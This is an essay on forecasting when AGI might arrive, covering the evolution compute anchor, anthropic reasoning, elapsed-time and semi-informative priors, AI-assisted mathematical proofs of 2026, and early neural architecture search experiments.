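She took the first neurons to be about 600 million years old, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For the computation going on at any moment, she used nematodes, tiny worms that number about 10^21. She assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP a second, a little more than one for each of the 7,500 or so connections in the nervous system of a well-studied species. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP a second. Today's seven billion humans perform nearly as much, by her estimate, but for most of the period there were no humans. The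 total is

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the anchor at 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's report gives 10^41. Running Shulman and Bostrom's simulation for its full year at 10^34 FLOPS would take 3 × 10^41 FLOP, so the two estimates nearly agree once the low end is corrected, even though one is based on insects and the other on worms.

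The energy available to evolution provides a rough check on estimates of its computation. Ege Erdil treated the Earth as a computer powered by sunlight and estimated that evolution could have performed 10^45 FLOP in a billion years. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) replaced his assumed efficiency with that of the human body and got 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The paper offers this as an upper bound, although it is about five times smaller than the quantity it is meant to bound, a difference that matters little in a check this rough.

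An exaflop supercomputer would take about three quadrillion years to perform the anchor's 10^41 FLOP. Cotra assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second and takes a billion seconds to mature, so one lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP and the anchor is enough for 10^17 lifetimes. If each lifetime is one trial, thirty groups that together ran 3,000 trials a year would need 33 trillion years. This is absurd as a forecast, and Cotra, who was sceptical that evolution was the best yardstick, gave the anchor a weight of only 10%.

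She did think the evolution anchor worked fairly well as an upper bound. She thought there was about a 10% chance that training with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than that. She considered 25% defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Evolution used that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. The comparison is good evidence that engineers can produce some skills with far less computation than evolution used, but it is weaker evidence about general intelligence, which AlphaStar lacked.

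### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Humans would therefore see that evolution had succeeded whether evolving intelligence was easy or almost impossible. Both forms of the argument depend on it not being hard. If it was hard, engineers might have to simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets before one run produced intelligence.

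How much this matters depends on how to reason from the fact that one exists, which is an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. Easy evolution produces far more of them, so someone who began with even odds would come to consider it 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. This defeats the objection completely but uses almost no biological evidence, which Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge some people will find objectionable.

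Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some relevant kind. Every such observer comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligent life, so the fact that it did so on Earth is not, by itself, evidence that it was easy. Steps that evolution took more than once are better evidence, because observers could exist even if those steps had happened only once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck.

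The evidence doesn't establish how hard it was to evolve neurons or human-level intelligence. Neurons evolved only once among the ancestors of these animals, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. No other living species has reached human level, though humans may have got there first and taken the niche. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that would not scale up.

Timing gives a separate clue. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The chance of completing n such steps in time t is proportional to t^n. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, then among similar planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it evolves this early is

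(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n

The share is 21% for seven hard steps, the figure the economist Robin Hanson obtained, and about 1% for twenty. Human evolution therefore probably didn't depend on dozens of improbable steps. The same model implies that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged.

This limits the number of hard steps but doesn't show how hard each one was. Hanson gives the example of a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and whom we hear about only if all five open. Even if one lock would normally take a million years to pick, in the successful cases it will have taken about a quarter of an hour, the same as the other hard locks.

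Erdil estimated how much computation the objection should add to the evolution anchor. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he used a model of Hanson's in which a civilisation that expands across space arises on about one planet in 10^20, after roughly six hard steps, though anywhere from 3 to 12 is plausible. Simulating 10^20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude, but a single longer run would need far less computation, because the chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as t^n. To match 10^20 planets, a single run has to last only 10^(20/n) times as long, which is about 2,000 times for six hard steps and five million times for three. Erdil concluded that the adjustment is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to 10^47 FLOP at most. The adjustment could also be zero, because if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in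 the last ten million years, they came too close together to include several hard steps.

An increase of six orders of magnitude is about the size of the other errors in this estimate. The adjustment is only as reliable as Hanson's model, and nobody has observed another civilisation to test the model against.

### The cost of a world

Brains evolved in bodies that had to find food and avoid predators. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several attempts to include the compute needed to simulate this environment, and the results differ by more than thirty orders of magnitude. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggested the video game Minecraft as a possible benchmark. Running one copy for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41, but giving each of Cotra's nematodes its own copy would raise the total to about 5 × 10^48. A blogger estimated that simulating living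 things atom by atom would take 10^60 FLOP, even assuming only one operation per atom per second, which is implausibly low.

Shulman and Bostrom replied that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a copy of nature. Engineers could build one that rewards abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes, and could test each candidate with far less computation than simulating a whole life would take. That seems right, and language models have since learned a great deal from text, without a simulated world. But that text was produced by minds that had already evolved, so we can infer little from the models' success about how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search from the beginning.

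### Engineers do not search as evolution does

Steven Byrnes rejected the comparison itself in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He expects people to do the design work. If AGI development resembled evolution, people would instead write an outer algorithm whose automated search did most of the design work and produced an inner algorithm that was an AGI by itself, as evolution produced the brain. Engineers who wanted a flapping-wing aircraft studied birds and aerodynamics, built something, tested it and fixed it, rather than breeding generations of candidate bodies.

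He prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write to train a system. A person's learning over a lifetime then corresponds to the training run, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained system. Evolution corresponds only to the engineers.

Byrnes explains this division of labour partly by how much computation each trial takes. Automated search suits algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. One trial of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the principles behind learning algorithms are fairly simple, so people can design them. When he wrote, all the well-known learning algorithms were human inventions. Byrnes leaves room for automated search over hyperparameters and architectures, so long as it adjusts a limited set of options in a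 design that people understand.

If Byrnes is right, nobody will undertake the 10^41 FLOP project, but AGI won't necessarily come sooner. The argument from evolutionary algorithms offered a way to succeed without any new ideas by using an enormous amount of compute. Byrnes's account requires much less compute, but somebody has to invent a better learning algorithm, and we can't predict when that will happen from the amount of compute evolution used. In the sum of four times, his objection shortens T(search) and leaves T(idea) as uncertain as before.

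He illustrated this with the transformer. He thought AGI had not arrived because nobody had yet invented the architecture it needed, just as GPT-3, the large language model of 2020, had not arrived by 2015 because the transformer did not yet exist.

### Ideas that people may still lack

Evolution can also be a reason to expect a long wait for AGI, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski. He thinks a powerful mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, which evolution acquired through an exceptionally rich search. In his view, people have few of these ideas, and the performance of current systems isn't strong evidence that those systems contain the rest. He argues that without such evidence, forecasters should spread the probability of AGI over a long period. He gave a less than 4% chance that the leading companies' existing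 line of work would produce AGI by 2030.

He is referring partly to feedback when he calls a search rich. Natural selection can favour a genetic change that slightly alters how a brain learns, even if the benefit appears only after twenty years of life, because selection acts on the whole organism. Current AI training mostly rewards performance on single tasks, which are short and similar to one another. A search with that kind of feedback could keep missing improvements that take years to show a benefit, however many trials it ran. This worry is more specific than a shortage of computation, and the evolution anchor leaves it out because it counts operations regardless of what is being selected for.

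Demski agreed with Benson-Tilsen that general intelligence probably requires several ideas, but expected them to be much easier to find. Benson-Tilsen had said that silicon doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as piles of steel don't form bridges by chance. Demski replied that steel often becomes a bridge when people are trying to build one. He also stressed that researchers who fail can try again, and that they usually find out quickly whether a change helped. He put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at about 50%.

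They disagreed about the evidence too. Both accepted that language models were poor at novel work and needed far more data than people do. Demski thought size and training methods might explain this. He pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. With some changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the text, models reached the level of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 was a weak model. Demski replied that the budgets were small and that a larger effort might achieve much more.

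Events have favoured Demski on novel work. He had said that models made basic errors when he asked them to prove new theorems, but VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It would now be hard to argue that AI systems cannot contribute to original mathematics. It is still unclear whether they can supply a missing principle of learning.

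The two also disagree about how fast ideas can come. Benson-Tilsen thinks that most researchers never have an idea of the kind he means, that a lucky one has a single such idea in a lifetime, and that ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many such ideas. Demski counters that fields vary, and that an ordinary programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster with a few improvements. Neither figure comes from evolution. Benson-Tilsen says he takes his from the history of ideas, where it can be tested against the dates of past discoveries.

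## How long past ideas took to appear and to become working systems

Benson-Tilsen's claim is about T(idea), the time until someone thinks of the right sort of design. Nobody can calculate this time from a success rate per trial, because there is nothing to try until the idea exists. Forecasters have instead used dates to work out how long earlier ideas took to appear and how long people then needed to turn them into working systems.

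### The elapsed-time rule

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who argue that AGI is far off because language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. A paradigm here is a basic approach, such as deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Alexander granted the need for a new paradigm but disputed that this makes AGI far off. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so he estimated a median wait of nine more years for an equally large advance, with a 25% chance that it would arrive within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimated a median wait of sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it would arrive within five.

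He calls this reasoning Lindy's Law and does not write out a formula, but his numbers follow from a simple one. If a years have passed since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next is

P(T > t) = a / (a + t)

If someone looks at the gap between two advances at a random moment, the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a is the time already passed, the remaining wait is longer than t only if the whole gap is longer than a + t, which means the share already passed is less than a/(a + t). The probability of that is a/(a + t).

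The formula equals 1/2 when t = a, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. It equals 3/4 when t = a/3, so there is a one-in-four chance of success by then. The table applies the rule to four landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Last advance of that size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
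| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

The elapsed-time rule with a = 1.7 gives the same curve as the example of thirty groups with an uncertain success rate, where the chance of still waiting after t years was 1/(1 + 0.6t). As in that example, a forecaster who uses the rule assumes a constant but unknown success rate, and the average wait is infinite. Bostrom's fifteen-year guess for the neuroscience, based on the age of the field, was an informal use of the rule. The rule would have given a 10% chance of waiting more than 135 years.

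Alexander considers the rule an upper bound and expects the real wait to be shorter. Easy ideas run out, but a field usually gains researchers as it ages, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel. This is consistent with Kortum's finding that patenting stayed flat despite many more researchers. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are beginning to contribute to the work, so Alexander expects advances to come faster than before.

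The assumption of a random moment is the weak part of the derivation. Someone who applied the rule in 2018, a year after the transformer, would have given only an 11% chance of eight more years without an equally large advance, yet by Alexander's own list that is what happened. A reader's comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* describes a problem that shifts the estimate the other way. The number of people asking when AI will arrive has been growing, so they are not spread evenly over time. If that number doubles every few years, half of all the people who will ever ask do so within the last doubling before the answer, and the median wait is one doubling time, whatever the value of a.

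The choice of row in the table matters more than either objection. Alexander argues for the middle rows with a family tree of AI methods. The human brain is a network of neurons and has general intelligence, so AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. Even prominent sceptics of language models think the field went wrong only at a late branch of the tree. He cites Yann LeCun, who expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not language models, and Gary Marcus, who would combine deep learning with something else. If he is right, the missing advance is about as large as the transformer or deep learning itself.

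This is reasonable, but it relies on a list made in hindsight. In 2017 people saw the transformer as a better way to translate sentences, and few would have ranked it with the invention of multi-layer networks. An equally important idea may already be in a paper that hardly anyone has read. If so, T(idea) is zero and the remaining delay is the time until somebody notices it.

Alexander expects companies to notice a workable alternative quickly once they have a reason to look. He argues that the leading companies have no reason to risk money on one while language models keep improving with scale. If the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, then scale up whichever one worked. This requires the right proposal to be among them. Money for research outside the mainstream is scarce, and researchers with promising but unusual ideas may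 have moved on to something that pays, so the companies could have few proposals to try.

### Counting failed years

Davidson (2021) applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI did not yet exist. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI being developed by 2036.

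He started from Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes beforehand that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). The 64 years to the end of 2020 had all failed, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

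which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036. Nearly all the terms cancel, and what remains is the elapsed-time rule with a = 65.

Davidson rejected this figure because the same assumptions imply a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. He replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). His central choice was N = 300, so 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. In the elapsed-time rule, this corresponds to a = 363, of which 64 years are history and 299 come from a judgement that AGI is hard.

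Failure so far therefore changes the estimate very little. Six more years without success, through the end of 2026, lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. The estimate depends almost entirely on the starting value of 1/300, which Davidson took from comparisons he considered weak. He found it most informative to compare with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures missing from the list. This gave values from 1/50 for an optimist to 1/300 for a cautious forecaster, and he thought it hard to justify anything below 1/3,000. The rarity of technologies that transformed work and society suggested an upper limit of about 1/130.

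A year is also a crude unit of effort, since many more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second version counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years spent on AI grows by 1%. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. Such a field has about four trials a year. AI publications had been growing at 11.4% a year, which gives almost eleven trials a year and raises the central probability of AGI by 2036 to 8%. A third version counts a trial for each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run and gives 15%. After weighting all three and allowing a 10% chance that nobody will ever develop AGI, he settled on 8%, and considered anything from 1% to 18% defensible.

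A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* dismissed the method as useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial". Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He agreed that research is not a series of independent attempts, but argued that the results depend on the choice of inputs, not on the assumption of repeated trials. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the yearly chance of AGI started much lower but came within a factor of two of the simpler model's after a few decades.

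A more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores how close existing systems are to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems then fell far short. It now makes them too low, because someone starting from the method's estimate of one chance in 370 for the coming year would raise it after seeing what AI systems can do in late 2026.

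### Mathematical conjectures and the proofs of 2026

Mathematics has better records than most fields because conjectures and their proofs can usually be dated. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* covers conjectures that the research group AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014, with their status updated in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. On that curve, the chance that a conjecture is still open t years after someone posed it is 2^(−t/117), and an open conjecture has about one chance in 169 of being resolved in any given year. Davidson used this figure as another of his comparisons. He thought it was the least informative of them, despite having the best data, because he doubted that building AGI resembles proving a theorem.

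If waiting times follow an exponential curve, the expected remaining wait for a proof is the same for a conjecture that has stood for a century as for one posed yesterday. Under the elapsed-time rule, the expected wait grows with every year of failure. The data are not enough to determine which is right for ideas in general. Bergal notes that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make waits look too short, and may remember others only because they were hard, which would make waits look too long.

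AI systems broke the pattern in 2026. Williams (2026) describes the sequence of results in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for a proof checker.

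None of these waits is unusual on its own. The Riemann hypothesis stood for 167 years, and under the curve, a conjecture has a 37% chance of lasting at least that long. But the curve does not explain why the solutions came so close together. Navier–Stokes and Riemann are two of the seven Millennium problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each, and six of the seven were open when the year began. If each of the six had a one in 169 chance of being solved that year, the probability that two or more would be solved was about one in 1,900.

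Few people expected the proof, even shortly before it appeared. In August Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed, though it improved a related result. Three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Williams adds that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that a panel of forecasters with strong records had put the chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year at 10%. At the historical rate, the chance of solving any of the five problems left after Navier–Stokes in a full year is only 3%, so the panel had already allowed for some acceleration.

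The bunching suggests a common cause. The fitted curve treats the solutions of different conjectures as independent chance events, but a tool good enough to solve one hard problem may soon solve many. Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic formulas, VP and VNP, are different, which mathematicians had been trying to show since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the two proofs establish different bounds, so the second was not simply a copy of the first. However, AI may not fully explain the year's timing. Williams reports that mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had begun sharing months earlier.

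The 117-year half-life measures how fast human mathematicians worked, not a property of the conjectures, so it is not evidence that a missing idea in AI will take a century. Davidson's rate per attempt is more helpful because it might still hold now that AI systems make far more attempts in a year, whereas the rate per year did not.

How much of this speed carries over to AI architectures depends on how much work it takes to check an attempt. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) guesses that translating OpenAI's 166-page proof into machine-checkable form would once have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Researchers can't check a new learning algorithm this way. They have to train a system with it to find out whether it works, and an algorithm that does poorly in a small trial may still be the right one. The proofs of 2026 are therefore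 a good reason to give more weight to short waits for ideas, but a weaker reason to expect an architecture at the same speed.

### Byrnes's estimate for a new algorithm

Once the idea exists, somebody has to turn it into a system. Byrnes estimated this part in 2021, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, for the case in which the missing idea is the brain's own method of learning. He adopted four assumptions for the purpose, without fully believing them:

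- Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", and it looks like a learning algorithm.
- The algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and not just a new architecture for them.
- People could understand it, but nobody yet knows how it works.
- Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, before any other approach gets there.

His clock starts when researchers understand the algorithm, so the estimate leaves out T(idea) altogether.

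Byrnes used the history of deep learning to estimate how long the tools would take to develop. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, appeared in 2012. Google released TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, in 2015. The rival library PyTorch and Google's first specialised chip followed in 2016, and by 2019 OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion adjustable numbers. Getting from AlexNet to training at industrial scale therefore took seven years. Byrnes thought a new algorithm would need less time because much of what the field had built would carry over, including the servers, the engineers who know how to spread a computation over many chips, and the willingness to spend millions on training one model. His median guess was between three and six years.

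He estimated the length of the training run by scaling up from AlphaStar, which took 14 days to train. Cotra's estimate of the computation a human brain does in thirty years is ten times AlphaStar's total, so at the same pace the run would take 140 days. The system would process about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time.

The run could take much longer if the algorithm is hard to split across chips. One comparison, based on how fast computers pass messages between their parts, implied that the supercomputers of 2015 were slightly too slow to simulate a brain in real time, so a thirty-year education would take them at least thirty years. Byrnes replied that most connections in the brain are short. If each of 400 chips handled one small cube of tissue, most messages would stay on one chip, and by his rough calculation the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of what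 the comparison assumed.

The other risk is that a computer needs far more operations than a brain to learn the same things. Cotra had centred her estimate of this factor on 1,000, which at AlphaStar's pace would turn 140 days into 383 years. Byrnes expected the factor to fall well below 1 after a few years of optimisation. His example was a circuit of perhaps thirty neurons that produces a steady rhythm. Simulating every neuron takes a lot of computation, but a programmer who knows what the circuit is for can replace it with a single line of code that calculates a sine wave. The argument is sound for circuits whose purpose somebody understands, but nobody knows how much of the brain will turn out to be like that.

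He thought one or two full-length runs might be enough, after many smaller studies. He believed OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only once at full size, after working out the settings on smaller models. Adding the pieces together, he called it "plausible" that researchers would need less than ten years to get from understanding the algorithm to having transformative AI. By "plausible" he meant a probability above about 25%, so his estimate allows for a 70% chance that they would need longer.

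Building the tools, T(build), takes three to six years, and two runs of 140 days, T(run), bring the total to about four to seven. That leaves at least three of the ten years for everything else, including the smaller studies, which are the trials whose number depends on p. In the example of thirty independent groups, reaching 90% confidence takes under five months if p is 1/500 but 3.8 years if p is 1/5,000. The longer search could push the total past ten years unless the groups search while they are still building the tools.

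### A simple core or twenty parts

By 2025 Byrnes expected the final stage of development to be much shorter than he had before. Once a brain-like system does anything that looks impressive and on the way to AGI, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of further research, and no more than about two calendar years. He now expects a training run from scratch to last perhaps a couple of weeks, and he guesses that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough to run the system. These estimates are in addition to the years of tool-making. He believes most of the work comes earlier, while the method can do only toy problems and only a small circle pays attention to it.

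His reason is that intelligence seems to have a fairly simple core. Like Bostrom in 1998, he points to the uniformity of the cortex and to how little evolution separates humans from other apes, and he adds that the genome specifying the brain is small. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to the brain's design. If a few principles account for all that, a system may do nothing of interest until it has all of them, and then may need only more training.

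Other researchers doubt that an algorithm with a simple core would be quick to develop. A guide of about thirty pages could explain the essentials of language models, yet they took a large industry years of work. The first version of a brain-like algorithm would probably waste most of its computation, perhaps needing a thousand times as much as a person uses to learn the same skills. Companies would run that version on their largest machines, or combine it with language models, long before anyone could run a good version on a graphics card. Its abilities would then improve over several years as engineers made it more efficient.

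Another doubt is that intelligence may need many separate parts. The genome is small, but it has room for twenty innovations, each of which could be hard to find. Evolution improves brains in small steps and keeps only changes that help, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers who had found five of the twenty would therefore have a system that was either somewhat intelligent or intelligent but prohibitively expensive, with fifteen innovations left to find.

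According to the search formula, if p is 1/5,000, thirty independent groups need an average of 1.7 years to find a single missing part. If twenty such parts are missing and a test detects each one as it turns up, the average rises to 33 years.

The evolutionary argument is weakened by the fact that engineers need not find the parts in the order evolution did. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies the parts of a modern engine in an arbitrary order may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Rats may also have every important part already, and evolution may have needed a great deal of supporting biology to get from a rat to a person where an engineer would change one number. Byrnes thinks that the cortex is the missing part, and that AI researchers already know the other learning methods the brain uses.

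I would not expect further argument about the brain to decide this.

The history of AI offers some evidence for both short and long estimates. In 2018 only a paper or two had described transformer language models, and the best AI systems could not pass a school science test for thirteen-year-olds. Seven years later, language models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes uses this to argue that a forecaster should start from about even odds that a new paradigm can go from obscure papers to AGI within seven years. Sceptics can answer that those seven years did not end in AGI, or they can count from an earlier date. The mathematics of backpropagation dates from 1970, 42 years before the method's first great success, AlexNet, in 2012.

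### Computers that already exist

Much of that 42-year gap was spent waiting for faster computers and more data, and Alexander thinks the next paradigm won't require the same wait. ChatGPT arrived five years after the transformer, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up. Companies have since built the data centres. If someone finds a new paradigm in 2030, he argues, any leading company willing to commit to it could quickly supply enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain.

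He probably overstates how much of the five years was scaling. His own list of landmarks has a separate 2022 entry for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. ChatGPT needed that as well as size. Existing chips and software also suit some ideas better than others. They were made for today's networks, so they would work very well for another deep learning architecture, but an algorithm as different from those networks as the one in Byrnes's second assumption might run badly on them. This explains most of the difference between Alexander's quick start and Byrnes's three to six years, since they are thinking of advances of different sizes.

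Reasoning models show how fast a small advance can spread. These language models learn to work through a long chain of steps before they reply, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and kept the details of its training secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and Google followed on 19 December. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method.

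Four months is close to the shortest time that reproduction could take. The new method started from language models the companies already had, so it needed no new chips and little new software, and everyone knew from o1 that the approach worked. Some rivals may have begun before September, in which case they took longer than four months. The four months also exclude OpenAI's own work on the method, which a forecast of the first working system has to include.

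The forecast depends less on how long building takes than on how long the idea takes to arrive. Suppose the missing advance is as large as the transformer, so that a = 9. If building takes one year, the idea has to arrive within nine years for a system to work within ten, which has a 50% chance. If building takes five years, the idea has to arrive within five, and the chance is 36%. If the advance is as large as deep learning and building takes seven years, the idea has to arrive within three, and the chance is 16%.

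## Experiments with automated architecture search and tuning

Experiments in neural architecture search record how many designs were tried, because a program proposes the designs and counts them. Dates show only how long an idea took to become a working system. Every such search needs a search space, a method for proposing designs from it, and a test that uses little enough compute to repeat thousands of times. Most researchers limit the compute by training small networks briefly and enlarging only the best one at the end.

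Most early experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Researchers trained networks to classify the photographs and compared the networks' error rates on photographs kept out of training.

### Reinforcement learning, evolution and gradients

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, called the controller, to design others. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters, which are small pattern detectors that the layer slides across the image. With four options for each of these settings, there are 64^15 (about 10^27) possible 15-layer networks, not counting the different ways to connect the layers. A program built each network the controller designed, trained it for 50 passes over the data and measured its accuracy. It then adjusted the controller to make the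 choices that produced accurate networks more likely.

Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs. After some tuning, the best design had an error rate of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a human design, had reached 3.74%, and an improved version had reached 3.46%.

They also searched for a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies to each word in turn. The search space contained about 6 × 10^16 possible cells. They tried 15,000, or one in four trillion, and the best set a record on a standard test of predicting text. Seven months later, Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence, an option outside this search space.

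In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched a narrower space. Human designers often stack many copies of one module, so the group fixed the stack by hand and searched only for the modules, or cells. The controller built each cell from five blocks, choosing each block's inputs and selecting its operations from 13 that were common in published networks. This search took four days on 500 GPUs. The resulting network, NASNet, beat the best published human design by 1.2 percentage points on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, so the cell kept its advantage in a much larger network and on a harder task.

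*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to search the NASNet space. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate with one small random change, trained the copy and discarded the oldest network in the population. Discarding the oldest network rather than the worst kept the search from settling on a good design too early.

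One experiment trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about a week. The researchers ran five experiments with evolution, five with reinforcement learning and five with random search. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy by the end, and both beat random search. An enlarged version of one evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, set a new record on ImageNet.

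With either method, the program learns only how accurate each finished network is. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got more information out of each step by making the choice of design continuous. Instead of picking one of eight operations for a connection, their program computes all eight and adds the results in a weighted mixture:

output = w₁o₁(x) + w₂o₂(x) + … + w₈o₈(x)

The weights w are positive and sum to 1. Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network, can then adjust them a little at a time. The program uses half the training photographs to train the network and the other half to adjust w. It then keeps the operations with the largest weights, discards the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search space contained about 10^18 designs, and four runs of the search took four GPU-days (four days on one GPU).

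### Where the savings came from

The early searches trained thousands of networks, measured their accuracy and then discarded the networks. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) made every design in the search space part of one large network, so that designs share trained weights. Their program, ENAS, can score a new design without training it from scratch. It finished a search in about half a day on one GPU.

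| Search | Method | Networks trained separately | GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning, whole networks | 12,800 | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| Zoph and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, cells | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Real and colleagues | Evolution, cells | 20,000 | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Pham and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, cells, shared weights | none | 0.45 | 2.89% |
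| Liu and colleagues | Gradient descent, cells, shared weights | none | 4 | 2.76% |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The figure of 22,400 GPU-days is based on the NASNet group's report that Zoph and Le's search took 28 days. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks, which would halve the figure. Later groups also had faster chips. Cutout, a training technique that blanks out part of each photograph, lowered the last four error rates. Without it, the NASNet network's error rises from 2.65% to 3.41%.

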